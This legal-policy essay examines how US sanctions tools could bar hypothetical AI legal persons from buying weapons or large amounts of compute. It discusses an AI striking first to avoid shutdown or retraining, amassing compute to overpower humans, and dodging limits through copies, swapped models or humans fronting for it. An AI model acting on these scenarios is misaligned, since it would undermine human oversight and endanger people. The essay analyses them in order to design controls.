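# Economic sanctions as a model for keeping AI legal persons out of compute and weapons markets

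## AI legal persons and how sanctions work

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a state places on dealings with particular people, companies or countries. The United States runs most of its sanctions through the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and relies mainly on third parties to enforce them. Banks must refuse the target's payments, and sellers must refuse its orders. In a separate debate, so far confined mostly to law journals, some legal scholars propose that advanced AI systems should own property and make contracts, on condition that they do not buy the means to overpower people. Somebody would have to enforce that condition, and sanctions are probably the most developed tool that any state has for keeping a chosen buyer out of a market. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use them on AI systems, so any claim about how well they would work is an inference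 from what sanctions have done to people, companies and states.

### Legal persons

A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, and a company is the easiest example. If a company owns a warehouse, the building belongs to the company itself, not to its shareholders. The company signs the lease with the tenant and can sue if the tenant stops paying. If the roof falls on a visitor, the visitor can sue the company. The law treats companies this way without assuming that they think or feel.

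Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish natural persons (human beings, whose rights the law recognises because of what they are) from fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish. Cars and dogs are objects, not persons, and when an object does harm, the law usually looks for a person to hold responsible. They find that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects.

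An AI legal person would be an AI system that could legally own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. None exists today. Its legal status would be more like a company's than a human being's, so it would not need the right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

### The proposal and its conditions

The case for creating AI persons that matters most here comes from Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article by a law professor and a philosopher. Their concern is human survival more than the welfare of machines. They consider AI systems that can outperform people at most economically valuable work and whose goals differ somewhat from ours. Under present law such a system is its developer's property. The developer's best move is to switch it off or retrain it, and the system, foreseeing this, has reason to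 strike first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, although both would be better off at peace. Their illustrative payoffs, with the humans' number first, are these:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

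A contract not to fight would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the complaint. Courts can still enforce small bargains. In one example, an AI wants compute (owned or rented processing power for training and running AI systems) for its own project, and humans own the computers. The AI invents a vaccine and receives compute in exchange. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the parties can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would have brought, and the total keeps growing.

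That sum ignores discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than present ones. More trades cannot always make up for discounting, although Salib and Goldstein remark that it would in general just raise the number required. If every trade is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, even an endless series has a finite total. With their numbers, that total passes 5,000 only if each trade is worth more than 99.94 percent of the one before. A patient AI that trades many times a day could meet that condition, but one that expects humans to revoke its rights within a few years might not. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that the game has two stable outcomes, peace if each side expects peace and war if each expects war.

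The evidence cited here that trade restrains violence comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is suggestive at best for AI, since no party in those studies could copy itself or become vastly more capable than its trading partner.

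An AI's contract rights need support from property rights and tort rights (the right to sue for wrongful injury). Without property rights, anybody could confiscate what the AI earned, and without tort rights, humans could lawfully destroy it, so their offers would look more like threats. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs roughly these three rights, but no right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their affairs private.

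Salib and Goldstein themselves raise the problem that an AI with money could buy dangerous things, including weapons, influence, and the data and compute to make itself more intelligent. At first, such an AI might have reason to trade with humans because it could lose a fight and still gains from their work. But it might then use its earnings to grow until it could no longer lose and no longer gained from human work. In that case, granting it rights would have postponed the conflict and left humans with no hope of winning it.

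Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. One duty might forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. Others could prohibit investment in weapons or political influence. To help detect breaches, AIs might have to log what they use compute for, cooperate with monitoring and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or access to certain transactions, much as a dishonest attorney loses his licence. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the breach helped the AI towards ungovernable power, because a forbidden purchase may cause no immediate harm. These penalties depend on AIs having rights, because an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has nothing left to lose.

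Compute is what the AI receives in the vaccine bargain, but it could also make the AI too strong to need bargains. A complete ban on buying compute would block the trade the proposal is meant to allow, so any limit has to be on quantity. An effective limit might even help the proposal. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep its value longest where AIs are short of chips, since people do not need AI chips to live and an AI would rather pay a person than use scarce processing time on a chore.

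### The present law

No state recognises AI persons, and four American states have passed laws against AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee, and counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a ban, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported that the bill passed a Senate committee in April, but it seems to have gone no further. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a state with almost no AI legislation and a sponsor who hoped to bring some of his ideas back. *The Rights Monster*, a November working paper by Hoel and Aguirre (2026), still counted "at least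 four" states with bans.

Supporters of the bans worry mainly that if an AI were a legal person, its developer could blame it for harm. The Oklahoma sponsor told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) predicts that personhood would shield developers from lawsuits and entrench their political power. Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any grant of rights to AI starts a slide towards human disempowerment. Tony Rost criticises the bans in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) because none has an expiry date or provides for scientific review, so legislators have no scheduled occasion to find out if they were wrong. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* adds that a narrow legal status might be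 the best way to punish an AI agent that has its own goals, since a judge could, for instance, bar it from compute. Concern about accountability is a good reason to keep developers liable, but legislators can do that whether or not AI systems can be legal persons. A ban on personhood also does not solve the problem of AI systems buying compute and weapons, because, as AI Frontiers concedes, a sufficiently capable system might gather wealth without any legal status.

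Delaware is considering a draft bill that would create something close to an AI legal person. An AI agent would run an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which could sign contracts, own property and be sued as part of a supervised trial, Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC*. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that each company would have a single member, human or corporate, who must keep it adequately funded but is not otherwise liable for its debts unless the member uses it for crime or fraud. The AI would keep a log of its activities, and the company could conduct any lawful business except banking. Lawmakers may take up the draft in January 2027. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described it as a proposal in mid-November. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an* reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee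 has objected that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

Strictly, the legal person in Delaware would be the company, with the AI as its manager. The existing bans do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation, so AI systems could acquire most of the powers that Salib and Goldstein want for them without any legislature voting for AI personhood. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread its business over many thinly funded ones and a capital requirement on each becomes ineffective. Sanctions that limit how much compute each entity may buy would fail in the same way, unless the law added their purchases together.

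### How a United States sanction works

Congress gives the president the power to impose sanctions mainly through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets him restrict transactions once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. That limit matters for AI persons made in the United States. The president then issues an executive order describing the conduct or status that exposes someone to sanctions, such as supplying arms to a certain government or acting for a person already under sanctions. Under the order, the Treasury identifies who fits the description.

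OFAC's staff assemble a file of evidence, and the office then makes a designation, which officially places a named person or a defined class under sanctions. OFAC does not need a judge's approval to do this. It publishes the name on its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List), with identifying details such as aliases, addresses, passport or company registration numbers, and sometimes cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Anyone on the list is subject to blocking, which freezes everything they own within US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with it. The owner keeps title but cannot sell, spend or move the property without a licence from OFAC.

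Private firms then carry out the sanctions. Say the target is a shipping company and a customer in Dubai tries to pay it in dollars. The payment will normally pass through a bank in New York. The bank's software compares the names in the payment order with the SDN List and finds a match. The bank then puts the money into a blocked account and reports it to OFAC within ten business days. An American engine maker that receives an order from the same shipping company runs a similar check and turns the order down. OFAC can fine either firm for a forbidden deal even if the firm did not know whom it was dealing with, and a wilful violation is a crime. Firms therefore check carefully, and many refuse business that the law allows.

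Narrower sanctions, such as market-specific bans, prohibit certain goods or transactions and leave the person's other dealings lawful. Sellers and banks still have to check who the customer is, but they also have to check what the customer is buying.

Neither kind of sanction relies on the target's good faith, which is the main appeal for people worried about AI persons. A fine deters an ordinary company because the people behind it fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders, but an AI person might have nobody behind it. If it wants missiles, it still has to get them from someone, and an arms dealer has a bank account, a licence and employees whom a prosecutor can charge.

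### Denial, and a ban to test

Governments use sanctions to change conduct, to deny means and to signal disapproval, often all at once. American restrictions on Iran's banks and oil sales were partly meant to make its government negotiate over its nuclear programme. Freezing a terrorist group's money denies it means, leaving it less to spend on attacks even if it remains as hostile as before. When OFAC lists a foreign official who owns nothing in the United States, the listing is mostly a signal of disapproval.

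For AI legal persons, the purpose of sanctions is to deny them compute and weapons. Salib and Goldstein's penalty, exclusion from transactions after a breach, is instead meant to change conduct, since it works on an AI that behaves well in order to keep trading. That threat weakens when it matters most, because an AI close to being able to overpower people has little reason to care about losing its trading rights. At that point, the only useful question is whether it can get the hardware. The better measure of past sanctions here is therefore whether forbidden goods reached the forbidden buyer, in what quantity and after how long a delay, rather than their mixed record of changing governments' minds.

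Suppose a state recognises AI persons and lets them own property, make contracts, sue, and trade in every ordinary market, but bars them from acquiring weapons or more than a set amount of compute. "Acquiring" includes buying, renting, and receiving as a gift, as well as purchases someone else makes on the AI person's behalf. The rule applies to every AI person from the day it comes into existence, whether or not it has done anything wrong. The ban is limited to these two markets because blocking everything AI persons own would remove the stake in peace that their rights are meant to create. The rule omits two of Salib and Goldstein's duties, those on political influence and self-improvement, because often no seller could refuse the sale. The compute limit still restricts self-improvement indirectly, since compute is the main input to it that can be bought. The exact limit is left open here,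 but it must be high enough to leave AI persons something worth trading for.

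## Designation of those to be excluded

Sellers can enforce a ban on sales to AI persons only if they know whom to refuse. Existing sanctions either name the people to be refused or describe a class and block everyone who fits it, including people OFAC has not identified.

### Listing by name and by class

The SDN List identifies sanctioned parties by name. A shipowner or bank that fits the description in an executive order can usually go on trading until OFAC lists it. The exception is an unlisted company that is blocked because of who owns it.

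The sanctions on Iran's government apply to a defined class. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2012) implement Executive Order 13599, which blocks the property of the Government of Iran and of Iranian financial institutions. The definition of the government includes ministries, the central bank, companies the state owns or controls, and anyone acting for them. According to OFAC's *FAQs regarding new Executive Order Blocking Property of the Government of Iran*, the order covers anyone who meets the definition, whether or not they are on the SDN List.

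OFAC still publishes the names it knows. It tags them "IRAN", which lets banks distinguish people listed for what they are from those listed for something they did, such as supporting terrorism (OFAC, *Is there a difference between entities that have been designated*). In January 2016, when the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect, OFAC moved some of the tagged names from the SDN List to a separate list (Federal Register, 2016). Most dealings with them remained illegal for Americans. OFAC (2016) warned that the prohibition applied to anyone who met the definition, inside or outside Iran, whether or not OFAC had identified them.

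A class can also cover things that nobody had in mind when defining it. OFAC counts Iranian cryptocurrency exchanges as financial institutions, so the 2012 order blocks a new exchange on the day it opens, with no further listing.

The Cuban Assets Control Regulations of 1963 go furthest, blocking the property of Cuban nationals because of their nationality. A general licence lifts the block for those who have settled permanently in another country. A farmer outside Havana is therefore a blocked person under American law, even though he has done nothing and OFAC does not know his name.

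The ban on AI persons resembles the Cuban rule more than the SDN List, since it applies from the first day and requires no misconduct. Listing by name would also be too slow, because OFAC's staff have to assemble a file on each target and somebody could create a new AI person faster than that. Listing would still be useful for narrower purposes, such as imposing a heavier penalty on an AI person that broke the ban or on the people who helped it.

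The weakness of a class rule is that the seller has to work out who belongs to the class. Sellers can often identify Cubans and Iranian banks from passports and banking licences, which already exist for other reasons. AI persons have no comparable documents, so a state would have to issue some. It might keep a register of permitted AI persons and tell sellers to deal only with buyers who can show that they are on it or are not AI persons.

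| | Whom the seller refuses | What the seller checks | Who slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listing by name** | AI persons that an agency has named | The buyer's name against a list | Any AI person not yet named |
| **Listing by class** | Every AI person | Whether the buyer is an AI person | An AI person that passes as a human or a company |
| **Register** | Anyone who cannot prove who they are | The buyer's papers | An AI person with borrowed papers |

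Alexander and colleagues quote the United Nations' working definition of legal identity, under which a civil registry confers identity at birth by issuing a certificate and retires it at death. Companies generally come into existence by registration. A state could likewise make registration the act that creates an AI person, so that an unregistered system would have no enforceable contracts. Such a system might still have money and find a seller willing to take it, so the ban would have to cover unregistered AI systems that buy on their own account as well as registered AI persons.

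The compute limit is a limit on quantity, so somebody has to keep a running total for each AI person across all its suppliers. A register can hold that total, which gives it a large advantage over the SDN List and a class definition. But it would burden everybody else, because human customers would have to prove before buying that they are human or have a company behind them. That seems tolerable for someone renting a thousand processors but absurd for someone buying a laptop. The best available combination is probably a class rule written into law, with a register as the means of proof for large purchases.

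### The legal basis

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would not support this ban in the United States. The Act requires a threat from abroad and covers only "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", as quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). An AI person formed in Delaware by an American developer might keep its money in an Ohio bank and rent servers in Virginia from an American firm. A president might be able to describe AI as a foreign threat, since other countries build it too, but no foreigner would have an interest in that property.

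Courts have interpreted "any interest" broadly. OFAC blocked the Holy Land Foundation, a charity in Texas, in 2001 on the ground that Hamas had an interest in its money, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2003. By the same reasoning, OFAC could presumably block an American AI person that was holding funds for a foreign government. It might also be able to stop an AI person from buying chips directly from a Taiwanese manufacturer, because the seller is a foreign national with an interest in the goods. That argument would fail if the AI person bought the same chips from a warehouse in Texas, which would make the ban easy to avoid.

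Foreign AI persons would be easier to designate, but existing definitions might not cover all of them. OFAC's regulations generally define a "person" as an individual or an entity, and an entity as a corporation, partnership, group or other organisation. An AI person that a foreign state had set up as a company would fit this definition. It is less clear whether the definition would cover an AI system that no state had recognised and that ran on servers in four countries.

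In *Learning Resources*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include the power to tax them, and struck down the tariffs that President Trump had based on the Act. The ruling does not weaken blocking. In a passage that six justices joined, the Court described the Act's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreigners or for controlling Americans who trade with other countries, and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. Justice Jackson, writing only for herself, found in the legislative history that Congress meant to delegate a power to freeze and control foreign property. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that her opinion is not binding.

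The ruling is discouraging for a president who wants to use IEEPA against American AI persons. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. He thought it significant that no president had read the Act as allowing tariffs in nearly fifty years. Only two other justices joined that part. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text. That approach might be an even greater obstacle to using the Act against domestic AI persons, since the text mentions foreign interests but not a purely domestic class. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the president's power to regulate imports, so there is still some room for argument about foreign-made chips.

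A domestic ban would therefore need a new statute, and Congress has passed comparable ones. Federal law forbids people with felony convictions to possess guns, and licensed dealers must run a background check before a sale. This rule covers a whole class of people, sellers enforce it, and it does not depend on a foreign threat or a declared emergency. Congress could presumably use its power over interstate commerce to do the same for AI persons. A statute could also define an AI person and specify how copies count, which OFAC would otherwise have to improvise.

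### Tornado Cash

OFAC has already tried to sanction software once, in the case of Tornado Cash, a "mixer", or set of programs that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Transfers on the Ethereum network are public, so anyone who connects a wallet to its owner can follow the owner's money. A user of Tornado Cash deposits, say, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) in a common pool, receives a secret key, and later uses the key to withdraw the same amount to a different wallet. This hides nothing if only one person is using the pool, but with thousands of users an observer cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

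The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when somebody sends them a request. Their developers published them in 2019 and could at first change them. In 2020, the developers permanently gave up that control in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty of the contracts became immutable, meaning that nobody can alter or delete them. Holders of a token called TORN can vote on some optional features of the project, but they cannot change the pools.

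North Korean hackers used the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) listed the Tornado Cash website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Three months later it replaced that listing with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses, and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised under the token holders. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software. Six users sued, including a man who had donated to Ukraine through the mixer because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. They lost in the district court and appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit.

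The users won in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that IEEPA allows the president to block property, that property is something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can control or keep others from using. The Treasury pointed out that its regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and that a user of an immutable pool deals only with code. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but he answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He also rejected the argument that the pools were services, because they were tools and a service in the relevant sense consists of human effort.

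The court did not have to defer to the Treasury's definition, because the Supreme Court had ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes earlier that year. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving such software outside OFAC's authority and left it to Congress to update the law. The decision concerned only immutable contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that developers who make their contracts upgradeable may bring them back under OFAC's authority.

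The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the SDN List in March 2025. A month later the district court in Texas ruled that the listing had been unlawful and barred its enforcement. Two of its developers fared worse. OFAC had listed Roman Semenov under his own name in 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

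An AI person would differ from Tornado Cash because it would be an owner. In *Van Loon*, the government wanted to block the software itself as someone's property. With an AI person, the government would target what the software owns or tries to buy, such as a bank balance or a lease on servers, which can plainly be owned. An AI person could also be a party to a contract, which was missing in *Van Loon*. The main holding of *Van Loon* would therefore not protect an AI person.

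Other parts of the opinion could still complicate sanctions on AI persons. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list, and that question would have to be settled first for an AI person. If a service has to consist of human effort, work that an AI sells might also fall outside rules that restrict services. Congress could easily fix both problems by statute, but an agency would struggle to fix them by regulation now that courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes.

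*Van Loon* also shows the practical limit of listing software. The pools kept working throughout the sanctions, and as Willett observed, the North Korean hackers could still retrieve their money. OFAC could scare users away, but there was no bank or other intermediary that could refuse the hackers access to the pools. Compute usually has a seller who can refuse, which makes it a better target for sanctions than the mixer was.

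### Copies, retraining and swapped models

When OFAC lists a shipping company, it relies on premises that hardly need stating, because companies nearly always satisfy them:

1. OFAC can name the target.
2. The target remains the same target over time.
3. A seller can recognise the target when it tries to buy.

AI persons are hard to designate because they are hard to count. Suppose 10,000 copies of one model are running at once, each with its own memory and customers. They could be one person or 10,000. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI can replicate as easily as someone copies and pastes a file, and they would deny AIs a right to reproduce partly because many copies acting together could upset the incentives that keep the peace. The count does not matter for a complete ban, since if no AI person may buy a missile, none of the copies may. It matters a great deal for a quantity limit. If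 each person may hold 1,000 processors, the copies could hold 1,000 in total if they are one person, or ten million if they are 10,000.

The law should attach personhood to a registered holder of property and treat the copies as its staff, much as a company with 10,000 employees is still one company. It would then need a rule for disputes between copies that claim the same bank account, but those disputes would be a problem for the AI person more than for the seller. Alexander and colleagues would reserve personhood for AI systems that are "suitably individuated", so identical copies might not qualify as separate persons anyway.

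An agency could identify a model by a hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so if a developer retrained the model, or the AI person retrained itself, the entry would no longer match the retrained model. If the agency listed the legal person instead, the entry would still apply after retraining, just as a company stays on the SDN List when it hires a new director.

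Listing the legal person also leaves a gap, because somebody could move a dangerous model from a listed AI person to an account with a clean record. The seller would still see a familiar name and a history of paid bills. OFAC handles a similar problem in shipping by listing vessels as well as their owners, using a number that stays with the hull when the ship changes its name and flag. Model weights have no equivalent of a hull to attach a number to. A register could require an AI person to report every change of model, and special hardware can in principle certify which file a computer is running, but the seller would have to trust whoever controls that hardware.

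A class ban holds up much better here, because retraining an AI person or swapping one model for another still leaves an AI person on the account. The ban fails when an AI takes over from a human. Say a woman opens a small trading company and passes every check with her own passport. A year later an AI makes all the decisions and keeps the profits, while she signs what it sends her. The cloud provider's customer file, which was accurate when she opened the account, is now wrong.

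The last case is a human who uses an AI as a tool. A biologist tells her assistant program to rent 200 processors for a weekend, and it compares prices and places the order. She is the buyer, so the ban should not apply to her. But her order may look exactly like one from an AI legal person, since a program sent both. Software that detects orders placed by programs therefore doesn't help. The seller has to find out whom the program is buying for, which the order doesn't show. If sellers refuse every order from a program, they will turn away many people like the biologist.

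For a class ban, a well-drafted statute could mostly solve the problems of naming and continuity. Recognition is the more serious problem, because it depends on what thousands of sellers can find out at the moment of sale.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Several groups have proposed that AI agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for instance by shopping or booking) should carry identification. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues suggested that each running instance of an AI system could have an identifier linked to information about the system, such as its operator and the incidents it has been involved in. Because each instance would have its own identifier, copy 12 could be distinguished from copy 9,000. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending the standards that already let people log in to one website through another. An agent would present a credential showing which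 human had authorised it and for what, which is roughly what the seller in the biologist's case would want to see.

Payment companies have moved faster than governments to identify AI agents. In October 2025 Visa announced a protocol in which approved shopping agents cryptographically sign their requests, so that merchants can tell them from other automated traffic. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still asking for comments on how existing identity standards should apply to AI agents. These schemes are voluntary, and their designers generally assume that the agent acts for a human or a company. They were not built to handle an AI person, which would act on its own behalf.

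Even a universal identifier, which proves that a buyer is who it claims to be, would mainly help honest AI persons. An AI person buying compute within its limit would gladly show the identifier, but one over its limit would withhold it. A seller can infer something from a missing identifier only if other buyers have credentials of their own to show. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. These would close much of the gap if people did not lend or sell them, but some people no doubt would if an AI paid enough.

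### Notice, reasons and delisting

Governments make mistakes when they list people, and American and European courts have insisted that those listed be able to respond. In 2004, OFAC froze the assets of Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity incorporated in Oregon, over alleged links to terrorism. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that OFAC had violated the charity's right to due process by telling it only one of the three reasons for listing it, and by relying on classified evidence without trying to reduce the unfairness, for instance by providing an unclassified summary. The court also held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets. But the charity stayed on the list, because the evidence was sufficient and the court thought a fairer procedure would not have changed the outcome.

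The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001 because his name was on a United Nations list. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the measure as far as it concerned him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to reply. The EU listed him again after sending him a short summary of reasons. In 2013 the same court ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons is supported by solid facts, and found that none of the reasons for listing Kadi was.

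An AI person that the US government listed by name could probably claim similar protection. The Constitution forbids the government to take property from any "person" without due process, and courts have long applied this to corporations, including Al Haramain. If a statute let AI systems own property, it would be hard to argue that they had no property interest for due process to protect. But no court has ruled on this, and Congress might try to write a weaker procedure into the statute that created AI persons.

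Giving reasons might also be riskier with AI targets than with human ones. A statement of reasons shows the target how investigators caught it. A charity in Oregon can make only limited use of that knowledge, but an AI person could pass it to every copy of itself the same afternoon.

A class ban raises fewer of these difficulties. When a legislature makes a general rule, the people it covers are not usually entitled to individual hearings about whether it should apply to them. A Cuban farmer can apply for a licence, but he cannot leave the class by showing that he is harmless. An AI person could likewise dispute only whether it was an AI person or had exceeded its limit. Humans whom a seller had mistaken for machines, such as the biologist with her 200 processors, would most need a quick appeal. The statute should give them one, decided by someone other than the seller, because a seller risks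 a penalty by approving a buyer but loses only a sale by refusing.

Delisting would be the hardest part to carry over to AI persons listed by name. OFAC's rules allow a listed person to ask for removal by arguing that the listing was wrong or that circumstances have changed. The person may also offer remedies, such as a company dismissing the director who caused the trouble. The natural remedy for an AI person is retraining, and OFAC could test the new version before delisting it. But OFAC would also have to know whether any copies of the old weights survived, and nobody can prove that none did.

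## Blocking all property or closing particular markets

A state that has decided whom to exclude must also decide which markets to close to them. Blocking shuts a person out of every market, whereas the ban on AI persons covers only weapons and large amounts of compute. The United States uses both broad and narrow sanctions. The choice matters more for AI persons than for most targets, because the case for giving them rights depends on their being able to trade.

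### How blocking works

OFAC writes separate regulations for each sanctions programme, but they share much of their text. A recent set, the *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025), implements an executive order against the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people in The Hague for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide.

Blocking applies to any property in which a blocked person has an interest. OFAC defines property to include money, goods, land, patents and contracts of any kind. An interest can be indirect or contingent, so a blocked person can have an interest in a payment that hasn't yet arrived. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) lists wire transfers, securities, real estate, digital assets and intangible property among the things that holders must report.

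A bank that stops a payment to a blocked person cannot return the money to the payer, because that would also be a dealing in blocked property. The bank must hold the money in a blocked account in the United States, at the interest rate it offers other depositors on similar sums. OFAC asks for copies of the supporting documents, such as the payment instructions or an invoice, with the bank's first report. Each year that the bank still holds the money on 30 June, it must report the money again by 30 September.

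According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the maximum fine for a late report was $3,550 if it was up to 30 days late and $7,104 after that. The fine could rise by another $1,422 for every further 30 days, for up to five years.

The blocked person keeps title to the money, so the bank cannot use it to settle a debt that person owes, and a creditor who wins in court cannot seize it without a licence. Any unlicensed transfer is void. Blocking can last for decades (some Cuban property has been in blocked accounts since 1963), but it is not confiscation, and the owner can hope to get everything back with interest.

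Civil liability is strict, so ignorance is no defence. In 2025 the maximum fine was the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction.

OFAC makes exceptions by issuing licences. Anyone who meets the terms of a general licence can use it without applying. In the ICC programme, general licences cover legal services, emergency medical care, food and medicine, and the bank's normal charges, among other things. A specific licence goes to a named applicant. One example from the same programme, *License No. ICC-EO14203-2025-1405217-1*, expires in August 2027 and is not transferable.

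Banks also reject transactions that are illegal even though no blocked person has an interest in them. They refuse the payment, return the money and report the refusal to OFAC. Rejection is the better model for a ban on AI persons. If an AI person ordered too many processors, the seller would decline the order and the AI person would keep its money.

### Narrower tools

In July 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, OFAC created a list of Russian companies subject to what it called sectoral sanctions. These restricted certain transactions without blocking anyone's property, as JD Supra's *OFAC Issues New Guidance Regarding Status of Entities* explains. Under OFAC's directives, Americans could not lend to the listed state banks for more than 90 days or buy their new shares, and a similar limit on loans applied to the listed energy companies. OFAC later cut the limits to 14 days for banks and 60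 for energy companies. An American bank could still process an ordinary payment for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

A September 2014 directive went beyond finance and forbade Americans to supply goods, technology and most services for deepwater, Arctic offshore and shale projects that could produce oil, if certain Russian companies were involved. Under it, the oil company Rosneft could buy an American pump for an old field in Siberia but not for a new well in the Arctic Ocean, so the seller had to find out where the pump was going.

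The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. BIS decides which items need a licence for each party and often announces that it will presume against granting one. The listing does not affect the party's bank account or lease.

BIS can also issue a denial order against anyone, including an American, who has broken export rules. The order usually lasts a set number of years. It bars that person from taking part in exports of goods that BIS regulates, and bars others from exporting those goods to them or on their behalf.

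In 2017, ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, admitted illegally shipping American goods to Iran and North Korea. BIS imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to a settlement. In April 2018, BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and activated the order. Within a month, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. The order cut off only one kind of supply, so ZTE could still rent offices and hire lawyers, but it could not make its products without American components such as chips. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE had agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

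| | What it forbids | Who is excluded | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocking** | Every dealing that OFAC has not licensed | People on the SDN List or in a defined class | Every American person and firm |
| **Sectoral directives** | Certain loans, share purchases and oil projects | Listed Russian companies | American lenders, investors and suppliers |
| **Entity List** | Sending controlled goods without a licence | Listed foreign parties | Exporters and foreign resellers |
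| **Denial order** | Taking part in exports of goods under BIS's control | People and firms that broke export rules | Exporters, resellers and their agents |
| **Ban on AI persons** | Weapons, and compute above a limit | Every AI person | Sellers in those two markets |

Suppose an AI person has earned $10 million from translation and keeps it in a bank in Ohio. It wants to buy eight GPU servers, pay a lawyer and rent an office. Each server typically holds eight GPUs, the processors on which most AI systems run, so the order is for 64 GPUs and might cost about $3 million.

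If OFAC blocked this AI person, the bank would freeze its $10 million, and neither the server maker nor the landlord could deal with the AI person. At 4 percent interest, the account would earn $400,000 in the first year, which the AI person could not spend either. If the rules matched those of the ICC programme, a general licence would let a lawyer advise the AI person, but the lawyer would need a specific licence to be paid from the $10 million, because the general licence for paying lawyers covers only money from outside the United States.

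Limits on loans and shares like those for Russian banks would still let the AI person buy everything it wanted, because it pays cash. A rule like the one on Arctic oil would be more relevant, and might allow servers for translation but not for training a more capable model. But the same server can do both, and a supplier can find out that an oil rig is going to the Arctic much more easily than it can find out what a customer will later run on a server.

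The Entity List and denial orders would not affect the lawyer or the office. If the AI person were abroad, the server maker would need a licence from BIS to export the servers to it under the Entity List, and could not export them to it at all under a denial order. But both tools govern exports. When a firm in Texas sells servers to a buyer in Ohio for use in Ohio, it exports nothing, so neither tool would normally apply.

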